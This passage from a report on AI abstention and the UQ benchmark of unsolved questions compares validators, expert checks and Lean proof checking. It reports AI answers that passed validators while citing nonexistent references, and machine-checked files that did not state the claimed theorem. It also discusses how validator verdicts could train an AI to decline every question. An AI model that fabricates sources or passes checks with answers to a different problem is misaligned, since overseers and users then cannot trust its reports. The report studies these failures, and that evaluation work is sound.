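| o3, three stages | 89% | 66% | 31% | none (never answer) |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 94% | 75% | 40% | none (never answer) |

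Claude with a simple prompt accepted almost everything, as a trusting rater would. The strictest validator rejected so many correct answers that an AI trained on its verdicts would do best to decline every question, unless the developer cut the credit for abstaining from 0.5 to about 0.2.

By the same figures, a validator adds little to a forced-answer test. If an AI declines an unsolved question and its forced answer then passes the strictest validator, the chance that the answer is correct rises from 13% to 40%. That is still below a threshold of 0.5, so the AI was right to decline. If the validator rejects the answer, the chance falls only to 11%.

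Validators are also a poor basis for comparing models. The top-ranked model depended on the validator, with four models ranking first across six validators. Simple validators also overrated answers from their own developer's models, as one would expect if related models share mistakes. The three-stage validator removed most of that bias.

At least one AI answer passed the validator for 144 of the 500 real unsolved questions. Experts, including some who had asked the questions, checked the answers to 91 of these and found correct ones for only 10, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited references that didn't exist. Nie and colleagues note that showing an answer is wrong is easier than showing it is correct, so the true share may be higher. UQ's public page, *About Unsolved Questions*, also lists 88 GPT-5 answers that passed, none confirmed by a human. The page includes no models from 2026,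 so it provides little evidence of what current models could solve.

UQ ranks models by how many questions they have verifiably solved. Like other accuracy scores, this encourages guessing, but a guess can be worth making on an open problem. At a success rate of 11%, an attempt does more good than harm on average if a wrong answer does less than about an eighth as much harm as a correct one does good. A solution to a problem people have failed to solve for years may well be worth eight wasted checks, provided that the AI presents it as an attempt and somebody competent checks it. If the user would simply believe the answer, the chance of success needs to be much higher to justify an attempt.

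In mathematics, a program can do most of the checking. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Neither group needed an earlier solution to compare it with.

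Somebody still has to check that the theorem in the file is the one in the question. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the proof through three separate checkers and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for the more general Banach spaces.

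A developer could test abstentions on open problems by requiring the AI to attempt a proof within a fixed budget and checking the result with a proof checker. If the AI regularly produces a valid proof, it should not have declined. If it never does, the abstention looks justified. This is stronger evidence than a rejection by one of UQ's validators, because a proof checker doesn't reject complete, correct proofs. The AI might still have had a sound argument that it couldn't write out in Lean.
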